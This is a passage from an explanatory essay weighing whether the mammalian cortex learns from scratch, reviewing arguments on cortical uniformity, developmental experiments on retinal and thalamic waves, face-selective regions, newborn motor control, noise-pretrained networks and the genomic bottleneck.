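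García-Cabezas and colleagues classify areas by how far their layers have differentiated, regardless of the area's function. They distinguish areas without layer 4, areas with a faint layer 4, and about three to eight grades of six-layered cortex, depending on the species and the system. These categories predict connections between areas. Axons from an area with simple layers to one with more elaborate layers start mainly in the deep layers and end mainly in the upper ones. Axons in the other direction start mostly in layer 3 and end in the middle layers. If the relation is causal, a genome that set only the degree of layering in each place would also determine much of the pattern of long-range connections, without a separate instruction for each pair of areas.

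Byrnes uses the gradual transition as an argument for *cortical uniformity*, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs a more or less similar algorithm. Some algorithms have no useful intermediates. A program that sorts a list and a program that checks whether a logical formula can be true have nothing workable halfway between them. Learning algorithms can be different. He gives the example of a residual network, an image-recognition network in which each block adds a correction to the signal passing through it:

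$$x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{in}} + F(x_{\text{in}}).$$

If the designer gradually removes units from the block that computes $F$, the correction shrinks until the signal passes through unchanged. The network can still learn at every stage, though less well. Layer 4 might gradually appear and disappear across the cortex in the same way.

This is a good reason to doubt that three-layer and six-layer cortex run unrelated algorithms. It is weaker evidence that they do similar things, because a smooth change in a setting can produce an abrupt change in behaviour. Take the recurrent unit again, without input, and limit its activity to between −1 and 1:

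$$r_{t+1} = \tanh(w\,r_t).$$

With $w = 0.9$, any activity fades to zero. With $w = 1.5$, it settles at about 0.86 or −0.86, depending on the sign it started with. So once $w$ passes 1, the unit can store a yes or a no. Marcus and colleagues list working memory in the prefrontal cortex, which they suggest relies on stable states like these, as a different computation from recognizing images. Both they and Byrnes could be right if the frontal cortex does something distinctive because of settings that differ by degree.

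The gradient also doesn't show that the connections start out blank, since a designer could shrink the blocks of a trained network as gradually as those of an untrained one. Byrnes's separate argument about layer 4 does address starting connections. In many areas, he says, layer 4 contains large numbers of tiny neurons called granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many different combinations. He thinks that which cell receives which nearby signal is random. If so, the neurons that receive the granule cells' output must learn what each combination means before they can use it, however strongly natural selection favoured a head start.

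That would be strong evidence if the randomness were established, but Byrnes says he isn't sure about vertebrates. His best example comes from fruit flies. Genetically identical flies have different connections in the mushroom body, the part of the brain where insects learn to associate smells with outcomes. Molecular tags like those Marcus and colleagues propose would undermine the argument wherever they guided the mixing.

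### From one algorithm to an empty start

The hypothesis of cortical uniformity goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who suggested in 1978 that cortical areas look alike because they perform the same basic operation, and that they differ in what they connect to. Jeff Hawkins popularized the idea in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. Byrnes's version is that a researcher who thoroughly understood one six-layered area would be well on the way to understanding any other part of the cortex. He allows that hyperparameters, connections and even training signals can differ from place to place.

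People often mean different things by the cortical uniformity hypothesis. In Open Philanthropy's *A lightly-edited email conversation*, Marblestone distinguishes three: all areas might perform a common computation, follow a common learning rule, or exchange signals through a common interface. He finds the common computation least plausible and the common interface most plausible. Expert opinion is hard to establish. *Survey on cortical uniformity* went to 135 experts and received six replies.

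Byrnes gets from uniformity to learning from scratch in four steps.

1. All parts of the cortex run roughly the same algorithm.
2. Adult cortical areas do very different things, such as vision, language, planning and motor control.
3. A single learning algorithm can end up doing very different things if it receives different inputs and training signals. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, can learn to generate text, images, music or robot movements.
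4. There is no other sensible way to reconcile one algorithm with so many functions.

Marcus and colleagues reject the idea that all cortical areas perform a common operation. They wrote in 2014 that after about forty years, researchers still didn't agree on what that operation was. They proposed a provisional table of ten computations, including gain control, working memory, the ordering of events in time, and *variable binding*, the temporary linking of a placeholder such as "subject" to a particular word. Like Makin and Krakauer, they doubt that the ferret results extend beyond primary sensory areas, and they knew of no published success in routing visual signals to an area as different as the prefrontal cortex.

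In *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity* (2020), Byrnes argued that one algorithm, which builds many small predictive models and combines them, could do all ten jobs in the table. Working memory, for example, might only mean that a model fades gradually after use. In variable binding, the sentence "You jump" might combine a model for "you", which predicts that a noun is present, with a model for "jump", which predicts a verb. The post was only a sketch, with no working program, and Byrnes has since added a warning that it contains mistakes and that he keeps it online only for historical interest. The table is also tentative, presented as preliminary and a guess.

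The third step is the most secure, because it concerns what learning algorithms can do and engineers have demonstrated it. The fourth is the weakest, because areas that run the same algorithm could also differ in function by starting with different knowledge. Two copies of the same transformer, one already trained on text and the other on music, run the same algorithm but contain different knowledge as soon as they are switched on. Evolution could in principle have given areas different starting weights in the same way. That would take a lot of genetic information, since the genome would have to supply separate weights for each area, so the fourth step depends on how much wiring a genome can specify. Uniformity makes an empty start more likely but doesn't imply it.

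Learning from scratch doesn't imply a single cortical algorithm either, since Byrnes's definition allows for many different ones. If Marcus and colleagues are right that the cortex uses many algorithms, Byrnes loses one of his reasons for believing in learning from scratch, but the hypothesis could still be true.

Zhu relies less on anatomy and more on what brains and machines can learn. His first premise is that input largely determines what a piece of cortex does. Besides the ferrets, he cites blind people who learn to navigate by echoes using their visual cortex, and a man who lost the left half of his brain at age five but later graduated from college with above-average intelligence. He also cites cats that saw only horizontal edges early in life and later could not make out vertical ones.

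The case of the cats doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses, because an inborn detector for vertical edges might waste away without use. The other two cases are open to Makin and Krakauer's objection that the capacity may already have existed, in the man's right hemisphere and in the echolocators' visual cortex.

Zhu accepts that ready-made circuits with triggers could explain the adaptability. He used to think this was the most likely explanation, because he expected recognizing images, producing speech and judging a position in the board game Go to need quite different and perhaps very complex mechanisms. He changed his mind when one general method, training large neural networks, did well at all three. Go surprised him most. The network in DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, choosing moves without looking ahead, reached a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of an earlier version that looked ahead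 and had beaten the European champion 5–0. He reasons that if general learning algorithms can do so much, the simplest explanation of the cortex's abilities is that it runs one.

This is a legitimate reason to take a general algorithm more seriously, and AI systems have become far more general since Zhu wrote. But it is evidence about what is possible, not about what evolution did. Zhu says that the conclusion is only as strong as the analogy between artificial and human intuition. One weak point in the analogy is the amount of practice. AlphaGo Zero learned from far more games than any person could play, and a learner with less data has more to gain from a head start.

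Jacob Cannell, in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), makes the boldest claim of the three. He thinks that evolution supplied only the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial architecture, and a small library of simple circuits, and that the brain learns every significant mental algorithm. He contrasts this with the *evolved modularity* of Cosmides and Tooby. Like Byrnes and Zhu, he cites the cortex's uniform appearance and the ferret experiments. He adds that copying genetic code takes energy and that evolution finds simple designs more easily, though he admits these considerations are hard to quantify. He also acknowledges an opposite pressure, because an animal would benefit greatly from having useful algorithms preloaded.

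Another of Cannell's premises is that many different learning algorithms develop features like those in the cortex when trained on natural sights or sounds. He calls this a computational proof that the cortex has one learning algorithm. It is good evidence that learning can produce such features. But if many algorithms learn edge detectors, finding them in the cortex can't show which algorithm it runs, or that V1 and the auditory cortex run the same one.

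Anatomists find the same areas in the same places, doing the same things, in every brain of a species. Cannell regards this as strong evidence for his opponents, but it is weaker than he thinks, because a learning algorithm that always receives visual signals at the back of the cortex will always learn to see there.

### Different objectives for different areas

Marblestone later developed a view between the idea that the cortex uses many learning algorithms and the idea that it uses one. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016), he, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording propose that the brain learns by optimizing cost functions, such as a network's error, and that evolution has given different areas different ones. The cost functions may also change with age, so that an infant's visual system first learns simple contrasts and later faces. They argue that it may take much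 less genetic information to specify a cost function that leads to a solution quickly than to specify the solution. They doubt that a generic learning algorithm, however powerful, would learn exactly what people need in the order they need it.

One of their examples is a preference for stability. Objects usually persist from one moment to the next, so a useful description of a scene shouldn't change too fast. An area could learn by minimizing

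$$J = \text{error} + \mu \sum_t \lVert y_t - y_{t-1} \rVert^2,$$

where the error measures how badly the area's activity $y$ describes its input, the sum adds up how much that activity changes from step to step, and $\mu$ sets how much change matters.

Suppose a spot of light moves across three positions in three steps. One possible code uses a separate unit for each position. Its error is 0, but each of the two moves switches one unit off and another on, which adds 4 to the sum overall, so its total is $4\mu$. Another code uses a single unit that stays on wherever the spot is. It adds nothing to the sum, but the best guess it allows is one-third for each position, which gives a squared error of 2/3 per step and 2 in all. With $\mu = 0.1$ the three-unit code has the lower total, at 0.4 against 2. With $\mu = 1$ the single unit does, at 2 against 4. Two areas with the same learning rule and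 the same input would therefore learn different codes if only $\mu$ differed. Marblestone and colleagues report that, in models, a demand for continuity has produced complex cells, which respond to an edge anywhere within a small region, and place cells, which respond when an animal is in a particular location.

In this example the objective is a setting, but other objectives come closer to knowledge. Marblestone and colleagues imagine a face area that first learns to detect anything like two dots above a line, and later improves using signals about social reward. The first training signal encodes a fact about what faces look like. Whether the cortex then learns from scratch depends on where the detector that produces this signal is. If it is in the brainstem, the cortex can start out empty and still learn about faces reliably. If it is a genetically wired cortical circuit, that part of the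 cortex contains innate content.

Simple innate signals can help a system learn concepts that the signals themselves don't contain, such as hands and gaze. Marblestone's essay in Asterisk describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which an infant starts with a detector for events where one thing makes another move. The cause is likely to be a hand, so the detector provides examples from which the system learns to recognize hands. With an innate face detector as well, the system can then learn to tell where a person is looking, assuming that people tend to look at their hands.

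The evidence that real cortical areas have separate objectives is indirect. Asterisk cites the fruit fly brain, where about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body. It also cites a 2023 survey of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate number of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that evolution specified in detail the parts of the brain that send teaching signals. However, the number of cell types measures how varied the neurons are, not what their connections encode.

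The proposal is also hard to test. Marblestone and colleagues point out that a network's own dynamics can embody a cost function, so there may be no separate circuit for anatomists to find. They also accept that almost any process can be described as optimizing some suitably chosen function. Their more testable claims are that the brain can work out how much each neuron in a many-layered network contributed to an overall result, and that evolution has tuned the cost functions to the animal's needs.

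Byrnes's version of uniformity allows different objectives, or loss functions, in different places. Marblestone, who helped write the main attack on uniformity in 2014, now endorses a picture close to Byrnes's. Their remaining disagreement on this point is mostly about how much variety a theory can contain and still count as a theory of uniformity.

### One objective and short connections

Areas could also specialize without separate objectives, because long connections take up space and energy. *Topological Maps and Brain Computations From Low to High* reports that most connections in the cortex run less than a millimetre, and that almost half of the human neocortex contains orderly maps in which neighbouring neurons serve neighbouring points of the retina, neighbouring sound frequencies or neighbouring parts of the body. Suppose a network learns by reducing one overall error $E$ plus a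 charge for wire:

$$J = E + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|\,d_{ij},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between units $i$ and $j$ and $\lambda$ is the price of wire.

Four units sit in a row at positions 1 to 4. The two labelled A work together on sounds, and the two labelled B work together on images. Their order affects the length of wire but not the error. If each pair needs one connection of strength 1, the total wire length is 4 for ABAB, 4 for ABBA and 2 for AABB. The layout with the least wire therefore has a sound area and an image area, though nobody programmed the network to form areas.

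The order BBAA uses just as little wire, so a penalty on wire length alone would leave the position of the areas to chance, unlike in real brains. Inputs that arrive at fixed places would settle the order. If sounds enter at position 0, images enter at position 5, and each unit connects to its input, AABB needs a total wire length of 8 and BBAA needs 16. It would therefore be enough for genes to guide axons to particular places to put the areas in the same order in every individual, and the genome would not have to specify what the areas know.

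But this mechanism can only arrange functions that learning has produced. Shorter wires don't explain why V1 already has its own neuron types and a sharp border in the human fetus, or why the frontal cortex has different interneurons. Marcus and colleagues also mention ocular dominance columns, stripes of visual cortex that respond more strongly to one eye or the other. Some species have them and close relatives don't, although shorter wires would presumably help both equally.

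## What the cortex can do before it meets the outside world

Some functions of the cortex seem to exist before the animal has seen or touched anything. Ferrets kept in the dark from birth have V1 neurons that respond best to edges at a particular angle. This kind of evidence most directly challenges the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, and it was the basis for Jan's objection to Byrnes.

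A cortical map that exists before sensory experience can be interpreted in two main ways, which correspond to the gene-wired and wave-trained edge detectors described earlier. On the *stored-map* interpretation, genes specify the connections themselves. On the *training-data* interpretation, genes only build a source of patterned activity, such as retinal waves, and a general learner in the cortex learns the map from that activity. Byrnes counts learning before birth as learning, so only a stored map would contradict him.

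Biologists call activity *instructive* if its pattern determines what a circuit becomes, and *permissive* if the circuit needs some activity to develop but would turn out the same whatever the pattern. The training-data interpretation is correct only if the activity is instructive.

### Edge detectors in animals that have never seen

Many V1 neurons in kittens and ferrets are already tuned to angle when the animals open their eyes, about a week after birth for kittens and a month for ferrets (Roy, Christie and colleagues, 2018, in the review *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence on the development of direction selectivity*). Ferrets don't need light to develop these neurons. Researchers found them even in ferrets kept in darkness from before the age when blurred light through closed eyelids can activate V1. Macaques are born with their eyes open and have tuned neurons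 at birth.

Sight seems to matter more for keeping this tuning than for creating it. According to *The what and why of perceptual asymmetries in the visual domain*, kittens that could not see with either eye for their first three weeks had normal orientation maps in V1, but longer deprivation degraded the maps.

Some features of V1 do depend on sight. *Development of visual response selectivity in cortical GABAergic interneurons* reports that inhibitory neurons in ferrets become tuned to angle only after the eyes open, and that four to seven days of vision are enough. Vision also affects how V1 neurons respond to natural scenes. Each neuron responds to a small patch of the visual field, and in normal adult mice it is more selective when the rest of a natural scene surrounds that patch than when a scrambled version does. *Experience-Dependent Specialization of Receptive Field Surround for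 Selective Coding of Natural Scenes* found no significant difference between the two surrounds in mice kept in the dark until they were 32 to 40 days old. Their receptive fields were normal in size, but the neurons had not adapted to what natural scenes look like.

Raising an animal in the dark doesn't stop its retinal waves, so none of these experiments can distinguish a stored map from one that the cortex learned from the waves. To tell the two apart, researchers have to stop the activity, and when they did, they got opposite results in two species.

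In *Development of orientation selectivity in ferret visual cortex and effects of deprivation*, Chapman and Stryker (1993) silenced the cortex of young ferrets with tetrodotoxin, which stops neurons from firing, and the neurons' tuning to the angle of visual stimuli did not mature. Hagihara and colleagues (2015) blocked spontaneous activity in developing mice, and this did not reduce the tuning, according to the review *The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits*. The neurons did need activity for a later reorganization, according to a Sainsbury Wellcome Centre profile of Kenichi Ohki, whose lab did the work.

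The mouse result has at least two possible explanations other than stored maps. One is that the tuning comes from the eye. Some cells in the mouse retina respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle, and *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* finds that they develop this tuning largely without activity from waves or sight. A cortical neuron that received signals from such cells could be tuned even if the cortex had no built-in information about angles.

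The other explanation is chance. Suppose a neuron happens to receive one strong input that signals light at some point and another that signals darkness at a neighbouring point. It will prefer edges that run between the two points, at whatever angle that happens to be, as the unit with random weights did in the earlier edge-detector example. New random weights would change each unit's preferred angle, but a large population would remain about as well tuned as before. If chance explains the tuning, the population would therefore contain no innate content by the re-randomization test.

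Chance explains neurons' tuning to angles better in mice, where neurons with different preferred angles are mixed together, than in ferrets, where neurons with the same preferred angle form patches. Ferrets are also the animals in which this tuning failed to mature without neural activity.

### Changing the pattern of activity

Retinal waves reach V1 through the thalamus, and in young mice they depend on the chemical messenger acetylcholine (*Cross-Talk of Low-Level Sensory and High-Level Cognitive Processing*). Mice that lack the β2 subunit of the acetylcholine receptor have abnormal waves in the first week after birth. *Development of Precise Maps in Visual Cortex Requires Patterned Spontaneous Activity in the Retina* (Cang et al., 2005) examined the map of visual space in these mutants. By day 8, axons from the visual thalamus ended imprecisely in V1, and the map was still imprecise in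 adults despite weeks of normal vision. Disrupting the waves with a drug during the first week caused the same defect, so an unrelated effect of the mutation is unlikely to be the cause.

Later recordings by Sun and colleagues (2008) showed that the mutants' retinas still produce waves, but with altered properties, so the mutants can't show what V1 would be like without retinal activity. They may be more useful for testing whether the pattern of activity matters, since the map lost precision even though the retina kept firing. A rough map still formed, which suggests that chemical labels on the axons provide the coarse layout and the waves refine it.

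Tuning to the direction of movement, by contrast, seems to depend on visual experience, at least in ferrets. Roy and colleagues report that ferrets raised in the dark don't acquire it, and that those kept in the dark for the first two weeks after normal eye opening didn't develop it in two or three further weeks of ordinary light. Yet three to six hours of watching moving stripes was enough to produce it in an animal that had never seen before. Roy and colleagues argue that experience is mostly permissive in this process, although the results look like learning from experience.

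In one experiment, the stripes moved alternately in two opposite directions, but neurons still came to prefer one of them. Small groups of neighbouring neurons had a very slight bias before the training, and this bias predicted which direction they would prefer. In another experiment, the stripes moved in only one direction. Neurons already biased towards that direction became much more selective, those with the opposite bias hardly changed, and those in regions with no clear bias shifted slightly towards the direction they had seen.

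Roy's group then built a model in which experience was instructive, and it could also explain the results. Inhibition in the model grew with each stimulus, which forced a neuron's inputs to compete, and the slight initial bias decided which inputs won. But a neuron in such a model should also adapt to the speed of the stripes. In the ferrets, training with slow or fast stripes left the neurons' preferred speeds unchanged. The group also found that artificially activating the cortex for a few hours, without any pattern, was enough to produce direction tuning.

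So the information about direction was already in the cortex before the ferret saw anything move. How it got there is unknown. Ferrets raised in the dark also develop the biases, but they still had retinal waves.

Mice don't need sight to develop direction tuning, according to *Postnatal Development of Visual Cortical Function in the Mammalian Brain*. Retinal waves may supply what ferrets get from seeing. *Retinal waves prime visual motion detection by simulating future optic flow* (Ge et al., 2021) reports that, for a short period before a mouse's eyes open, waves cross its retina in the direction that a scene would move as the animal walked forward. Disrupting the waves' direction altered direction tuning in the superior colliculus. This is unusually good evidence that the genome can provide training data about a specific feature of the world, though the neurons tested were in the brainstem,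 not the cortex.

### A touch map that forms before birth

The barrels in a mouse's S1 become visible under a microscope about four days after birth, but the map of the whiskers exists before birth. Antón Bolaños (2019) found it in embryos, as described in her doctoral thesis, *Role of thalamocortical input in the development of sensory cortical maps*, which includes a study published with colleagues in *Science*. They stimulated the touch thalamus in slices of embryonic brain and recorded the calcium signals that accompany activity in the cortex. About a day before birth, neighbouring spots in the thalamus activated separate columns of cortex. In intact embryos of the same age, touching neighbouring spots on the whisker pad activated separate patches of S1.

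Antón Bolaños and her colleagues then changed the pattern of activity in the thalamus without silencing it. They used mice whose thalamic neurons made extra copies of a potassium channel that makes a neuron harder to excite. About 78% of neurons in the touch nucleus had the extra channels. Thalamic waves begin in mice around embryonic day 14, and those in the touch nucleus end at birth (Guillamón-Vivancos, Aníbal-Martínez and colleagues, 2025, *Sensory modality-specific wiring of thalamocortical circuits*). In normal slices, large waves accounted for more than half of the synchronized activity. In the altered mice, the large waves disappeared, but small, mostly uncoordinated bursts continued and were more frequent than normal.

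Without the waves, the map in the cortex was blurred, with neighbouring spots in the thalamus activating largely the same territory, and barrels never formed. The map was still blurred in adults that had used their whiskers all their lives. The maps in the brainstem and thalamus, which process whisker signals before the cortex does, were normal. Dye placed in two barrels, or where the barrels should have been, travelled along axons back to the thalamus. In ten normal mice it reached the matching clusters of cells, and in ten altered mice it reached neighbouring clusters as well.

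A simple learning rule shows why waves might be necessary. Suppose a cortical neuron receives equally strong connections from three thalamic cells, at positions 1, 2 and 4 in a row. The connection from cell 4 is a stray. If synapses strengthen when they are active along with the neuron's other inputs, the push on synapse $i$ is

$$d_i = \sum_j C_{ij}\,w_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the strength of each connection, here 1/3, and $C_{ij}$ measures how often cells $i$ and $j$ fire together. Every cell has $C = 1$ with itself. During a wave, neighbours tend to fire together, so let $C$ be 0.5 for neighbours and 0 for other pairs. Synapses 1 and 2 each get a push of 0.5, and synapse 4 gets 0.33. If the synapses compete for a limited total strength, the neuron loses the stray connection. If the cells fire out of step, $C$ is 0 for every pair, all three synapses get 0.33, and nothing singles out the stray.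 On this account, genes lay out the thalamus and guide its axons to roughly the right place, and the waves carry the information about which cells are neighbours.

In the thesis, however, the cortex of the altered mice was too excitable, partly because of a glutamate receptor called mGlu5. When the researchers blocked the receptor with a drug, stimulating the thalamus again activated a narrow column in slices from these mice. Calming the cortex shouldn't have had this effect if the axons had completely lost their order. So the waves' role is partly permissive, in that they keep the cortex from becoming overexcitable, and some of the map survives without them. Overexcitability can't be the whole explanation, because the traced axons had spread too widely.

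The review *Epigenetic and Transcriptional Regulation of Spontaneous and Sensory Activity Dependent Programs During Neuronal Circuit Development* reports that the map visible on day 4 also depends on whisker input, and that newborn rodents' whiskers twitch during sleep. *Prenatal tuning of thalamic spontaneous activity patterns regulates somatosensory map resolution* reports that destroying the large whiskers before birth sharpens the barrels for the small whiskers on the upper lip, and attributes this to altered thalamic activity. Molnár, Luhmann and Kanold (2020), in *Transient cortical circuits match spontaneous and sensory driven activity during development*, conclude that the earliest connections form without signals from the sense organs, which reshape them as soon as the axons reach the cortex.

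A human fetus probably also supplies its own touch signals. *Sensorimotor Integration in Childhood Dystonia and Dystonic Cerebral Palsy* describes spontaneous bursts of brain activity in preterm infants from 26 weeks of gestation. From 28 weeks, bursts called delta brushes can occur spontaneously or when the infant moves a limb, in which case their location in the cortex depends on the limb. Each kick in the womb could therefore help train the cortex's map of the body.

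### Faces and other categories

Faces are a harder test of the training-data interpretation, because retinal waves contain edges and movement but nothing that looks like a face. If newborns had cortical regions specialized for faces, a stored template would be a natural explanation.

Newborn macaques don't seem to have the regions of inferior temporal cortex that respond mainly to faces in adults. Arcaro and Livingstone (2017), in *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth*, scanned newborn monkeys and found that their visual areas already had much of the adult layout. Each area had a map of visual space, and the areas formed a hierarchy that extended into the inferior temporal cortex. These maps could be stored in the genome or learned from retinal waves, which macaques have before birth.

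In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation* (2017), Arcaro, Livingstone and colleagues raised three macaques that never saw a face, because their caretakers wore welding masks. The monkeys developed normal maps of visual space and regions that responded to other categories, including hands, but no face regions. They also didn't look at faces more than at other things, as normally raised monkeys do even before their face regions appear. The researchers proposed that monkeys usually look directly at what matters to them, so the part of the inferior temporal cortex that serves central vision learns about faces. On this account, the face region forms in the same place in every monkey because the map of visual space develops before it.

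This result is difficult to reconcile with a ready-made face region, but the monkeys could also have been born with the beginnings of one and lost it through disuse, as the kittens lost their maps of angle. There is also conflicting evidence about behaviour. *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (Sugita, 2008) reports that infant monkeys kept from seeing faces for 6 to 24 months still preferred pictures of faces to pictures of other objects. That preference may come from the brainstem, in which case it would not require a face region in the cortex.

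Human infants appear to develop cortical responses to visual categories early. Kosakowski and colleagues (2022) scanned awake babies aged two to nine months and found responses selective for faces, scenes and bodies in about the same places as in adults (*Selective responses to faces, scenes, and bodies in the ventral visual pathway of infants*). O'Doherty and colleagues (2026) scanned 130 two-month-olds as they looked at pictures from 12 categories and found that patterns of cortical activity already differed between categories (*Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months of age*).

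A two-month-old has already had a lot of experience. Byrnes estimates that a three-month-old has had about 4 million waking seconds of it, which would mean over 2.5 million by two months, and parents spend much of that time with their faces close to the baby's. The macaques without face regions suggest that this experience matters. The infant scans are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that category regions take years to develop than against learning from scratch.

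In *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face selectivity in the lateral fusiform gyrus*, Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020) scanned 15 adults who had been blind from birth while they felt 3D-printed faces, hands, chairs and mazes. Touching faces produced selective responses in the part of the cortex where sighted people have a face region, so people can develop a face region without ever seeing a face.

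The participants had touched faces throughout their lives, though, so they could have learned about faces that way. The researchers suggest that the region's long-range connections determine where it develops, perhaps because they link it to areas that deal with social information. In Byrnes's terms, these connections would be architecture. The findings in blind adults and face-deprived macaques are compatible if connections determine which patch of cortex is best placed to learn about faces, and experience through any sense determines what it learns.

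The most detailed study of individual newborns also measured connections. In *Precision Functional Mapping of the Individual Human Brain Near Birth*, Labonte, Moser and colleagues (2025) scanned eight sleeping newborns over two to five days and found which parts of the cortex had activity that rose and fell together. Six babies provided enough data to compare the two halves of each baby's recordings. The patterns correlated at 0.78 on average within the same baby and 0.62 between different babies. Each baby had its own arrangement of areas. The sensory areas were as individual as the association areas, although the researchers had expected the association areas to be more so.

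Labonte and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of areas is largely in place shortly after birth. That weakens the idea that sensory areas must receive signals from the outside world before association areas can form borders. But the babies were a few weeks old at most, had spent months in the womb, and differed in their genes, so the study can't show which of these produced the differences. It also didn't test what any area responds to.

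### Who controls a newborn's movements

Tuned neurons and orderly maps help a newborn only if they affect what it does. According to Byrnes's hypothesis, the brainstem and hypothalamus should control everything useful that a newborn does without learning. He cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who argue in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition* that "cortical control of eye, face, head, and limb movements is absent at birth" and emerges slowly over the first year and beyond. They also argue that researchers on early childhood have repeatedly credited the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces.

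Delta brushes fit this picture, since they show a newborn's movements activating the cortex and not the other way round. The effects of strokes around birth also fit it. A baby who has lost much of the motor cortex on one side often moves both arms similarly for the first few months, and weakness in one arm becomes apparent only later.

However, Eyre and colleagues (2000) found that axons from the human cortex reach the part of the spinal cord that controls the arms, and form working connections there, well before birth. Their title, *Functional corticospinal projections are established prenatally in the human foetus permitting involvement in the development of spinal motor centres*, suggests that these connections help build the spinal cord's circuits. Newborns' arm movements can also appear purposeful. Van der Meer and colleagues (1995) attached small weights to the wrists of babies a few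 weeks old and found that the babies resisted the pull if they could see the hand. Buiatti and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical route for facelike pattern processing in human newborns*, recorded brain waves in babies one to four days old and found a stronger cortical response to three dots arranged like a face than to the same pattern upside down.

None of this proves that the cortex controls newborn behaviour. A working connection to the spinal cord might have little effect on movement, the brainstem might direct the weighted arm, and a response to face-like dots is not an action. The dispute over newborn imitation, which Byrnes gives as an example, is a reason for caution. Several well-known books present as fact that newborns copy an adult who sticks out his tongue, but some researchers found that babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music.

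Even if Blumberg and Adolph are right, their evidence supports learning from scratch less strongly than it seems to. A cortex that doesn't control the muscles can't guide movement, whatever its neurons encode, just as a fully trained network can't act if its output is disconnected. To show that the cortex starts out empty, researchers would have to find that it still lacks useful knowledge when its pathways to the muscles start working, and by then a human infant has had months of experience. An animal born with a more mature cortex would be a better test.

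### Networks that learn from waves and noise

Simulations show that a learner can get something useful from activity that the nervous system produces itself, as the training-data interpretation assumes. In *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns* (2008), Albert, Schnabel and Field generated artificial patterns with some of the statistical properties of retinal waves. They used these patterns to train an algorithm that learns to describe its input compactly, with few units active at a time. The resulting units responded to edges at particular places and angles, much like those the same algorithm produces when trained on photographs of nature.

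In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad and colleagues (2021) trained image-recognition networks on images generated by simple random processes instead of photographs, and the networks learned features that were useful for real images. The noise had to be varied and share certain structural properties with real images, but it didn't have to look realistic. With this strategy, a genome would therefore need to specify a generator with roughly the right statistics, which is presumably much simpler than specifying the resulting connections.

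Even unstructured noise can help. In *Pretraining with random noise for fast and robust learning without weight transport*, Cheon, Lee and Paik (2024) trained networks on random inputs paired with random labels, which contained no information about the world. The networks used a learning rule that sends error signals back through fixed random connections, which some researchers find more plausible for a brain than standard backpropagation. Training on noise brought the forward weights into line with the fixed connections, and the networks then learned real tasks faster. If evolution prepared brains this way, it would give them no knowledge, but they would have a head start in learning similar to that of Midler and Pan Vazquez's evolved networks.

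Recognizing faces takes more than detecting edges. Bednar and Miikkulainen (2003), in *Learning Innate Face Preferences*, simulated a visual system that received internally generated patterns before birth, including three dots arranged like two eyes and a mouth. They suggested that such patterns could come from PGO waves, bursts of activity that start in the brainstem during sleep. After this training, the model preferred face-like pictures, as newborns do. There is no direct evidence that PGO waves contain three-dot patterns, so the model shows only that the mechanism could work.

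The model also shows a limit of the distinction between storing a map and supplying training data, because a generator that produces three dots in the right arrangement encodes the same fact about faces as a wired-in template would. Byrnes's hypothesis depends on whether the generator is in the brainstem or the cortex, as it does for the innate face detector that Marblestone and colleagues imagine. But the location hardly matters to the question of whether a newborn has innate knowledge about faces.

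### Which findings separate the two interpretations

An experiment can distinguish between the two interpretations only if it changes the activity that the cortex could have learned from. The findings from dark-rearing, newborn macaques' maps, individual layouts in sleeping babies, and category responses at two months fit both interpretations, because in each case the cortex still had activity to learn from. Face responses in blind adults also fit both, since the cortex could have learned them through touch.

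Experiments that changed spontaneous activity suggest that it acts as training data that makes maps more precise. Mice with abnormal retinal waves have a less precise map of visual space, and mice without thalamic waves have a blurred map of the whiskers, even though the neurons kept firing in both cases. Both kept a rough map, which genes probably laid down. Tuning to angle in mice is the best candidate for a cortical feature that develops without activity, but it might come from the retina or from chance, and the ferret result suggests that such tuning does need activity. Experiments on direction tuning in ferrets show that what the animal sees doesn't determine which directions its neurons prefer, but the biases present before sight could have come from either genes or waves.

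The macaques raised without faces are the best evidence against stored content in higher visual areas, but there were only three, and disuse could also explain the result. None of these studies found a useful cortical output that develops without any activity to learn from, which would refute Byrnes outright.

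## How much brain structure the genome can specify

The case for a cortex that learns from scratch would be stronger if the genome were too small to specify any knowledge in the cortex. Neuroscientists have long known that DNA holds far less information than a full list of the brain's connections would take, a mismatch that Tony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory named the *genomic bottleneck*. Both sides use it in their arguments. Zador thinks that animals inherit most of their behaviour, and that evolution must have compressed it into rules for wiring the brain. Byrnes thinks the genome is too small to direct all of the wiring, so some of it is left to chance.

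### A list of every connection

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, estimated how much information it would take to write down which neuron connects to which. To pick one neuron out of $N$, a list needs $\log_2 N$ bits, or yes-or-no choices: three for eight neurons, ten for about a thousand. If each neuron has $k$ outgoing connections, the whole list takes

$$I = N \times k \times \log_2 N$$

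bits. For the human brain he used $10^{11}$ neurons with $10^3$ connections each, which makes 37 bits per connection and $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits in all. The human genome has about $3 \times 10^9$ nucleotides. Each is one of four kinds and so holds 2 bits, which gives at most $6 \times 10^9$ bits, or 750 megabytes. The list is about 600,000 times too long, even if DNA had nothing to do but wire the brain.

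The cortex alone gives a similar answer. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a paper that Zador co-wrote, put the human cortex at about 10 billion neurons and its wiring at $10^{15}$ bits or more. If we assume 16 billion neurons with 10,000 connections each, the list takes

$$1.6 \times 10^{10} \times 10^4 \times 33.9 \approx 5.4 \times 10^{15}$$

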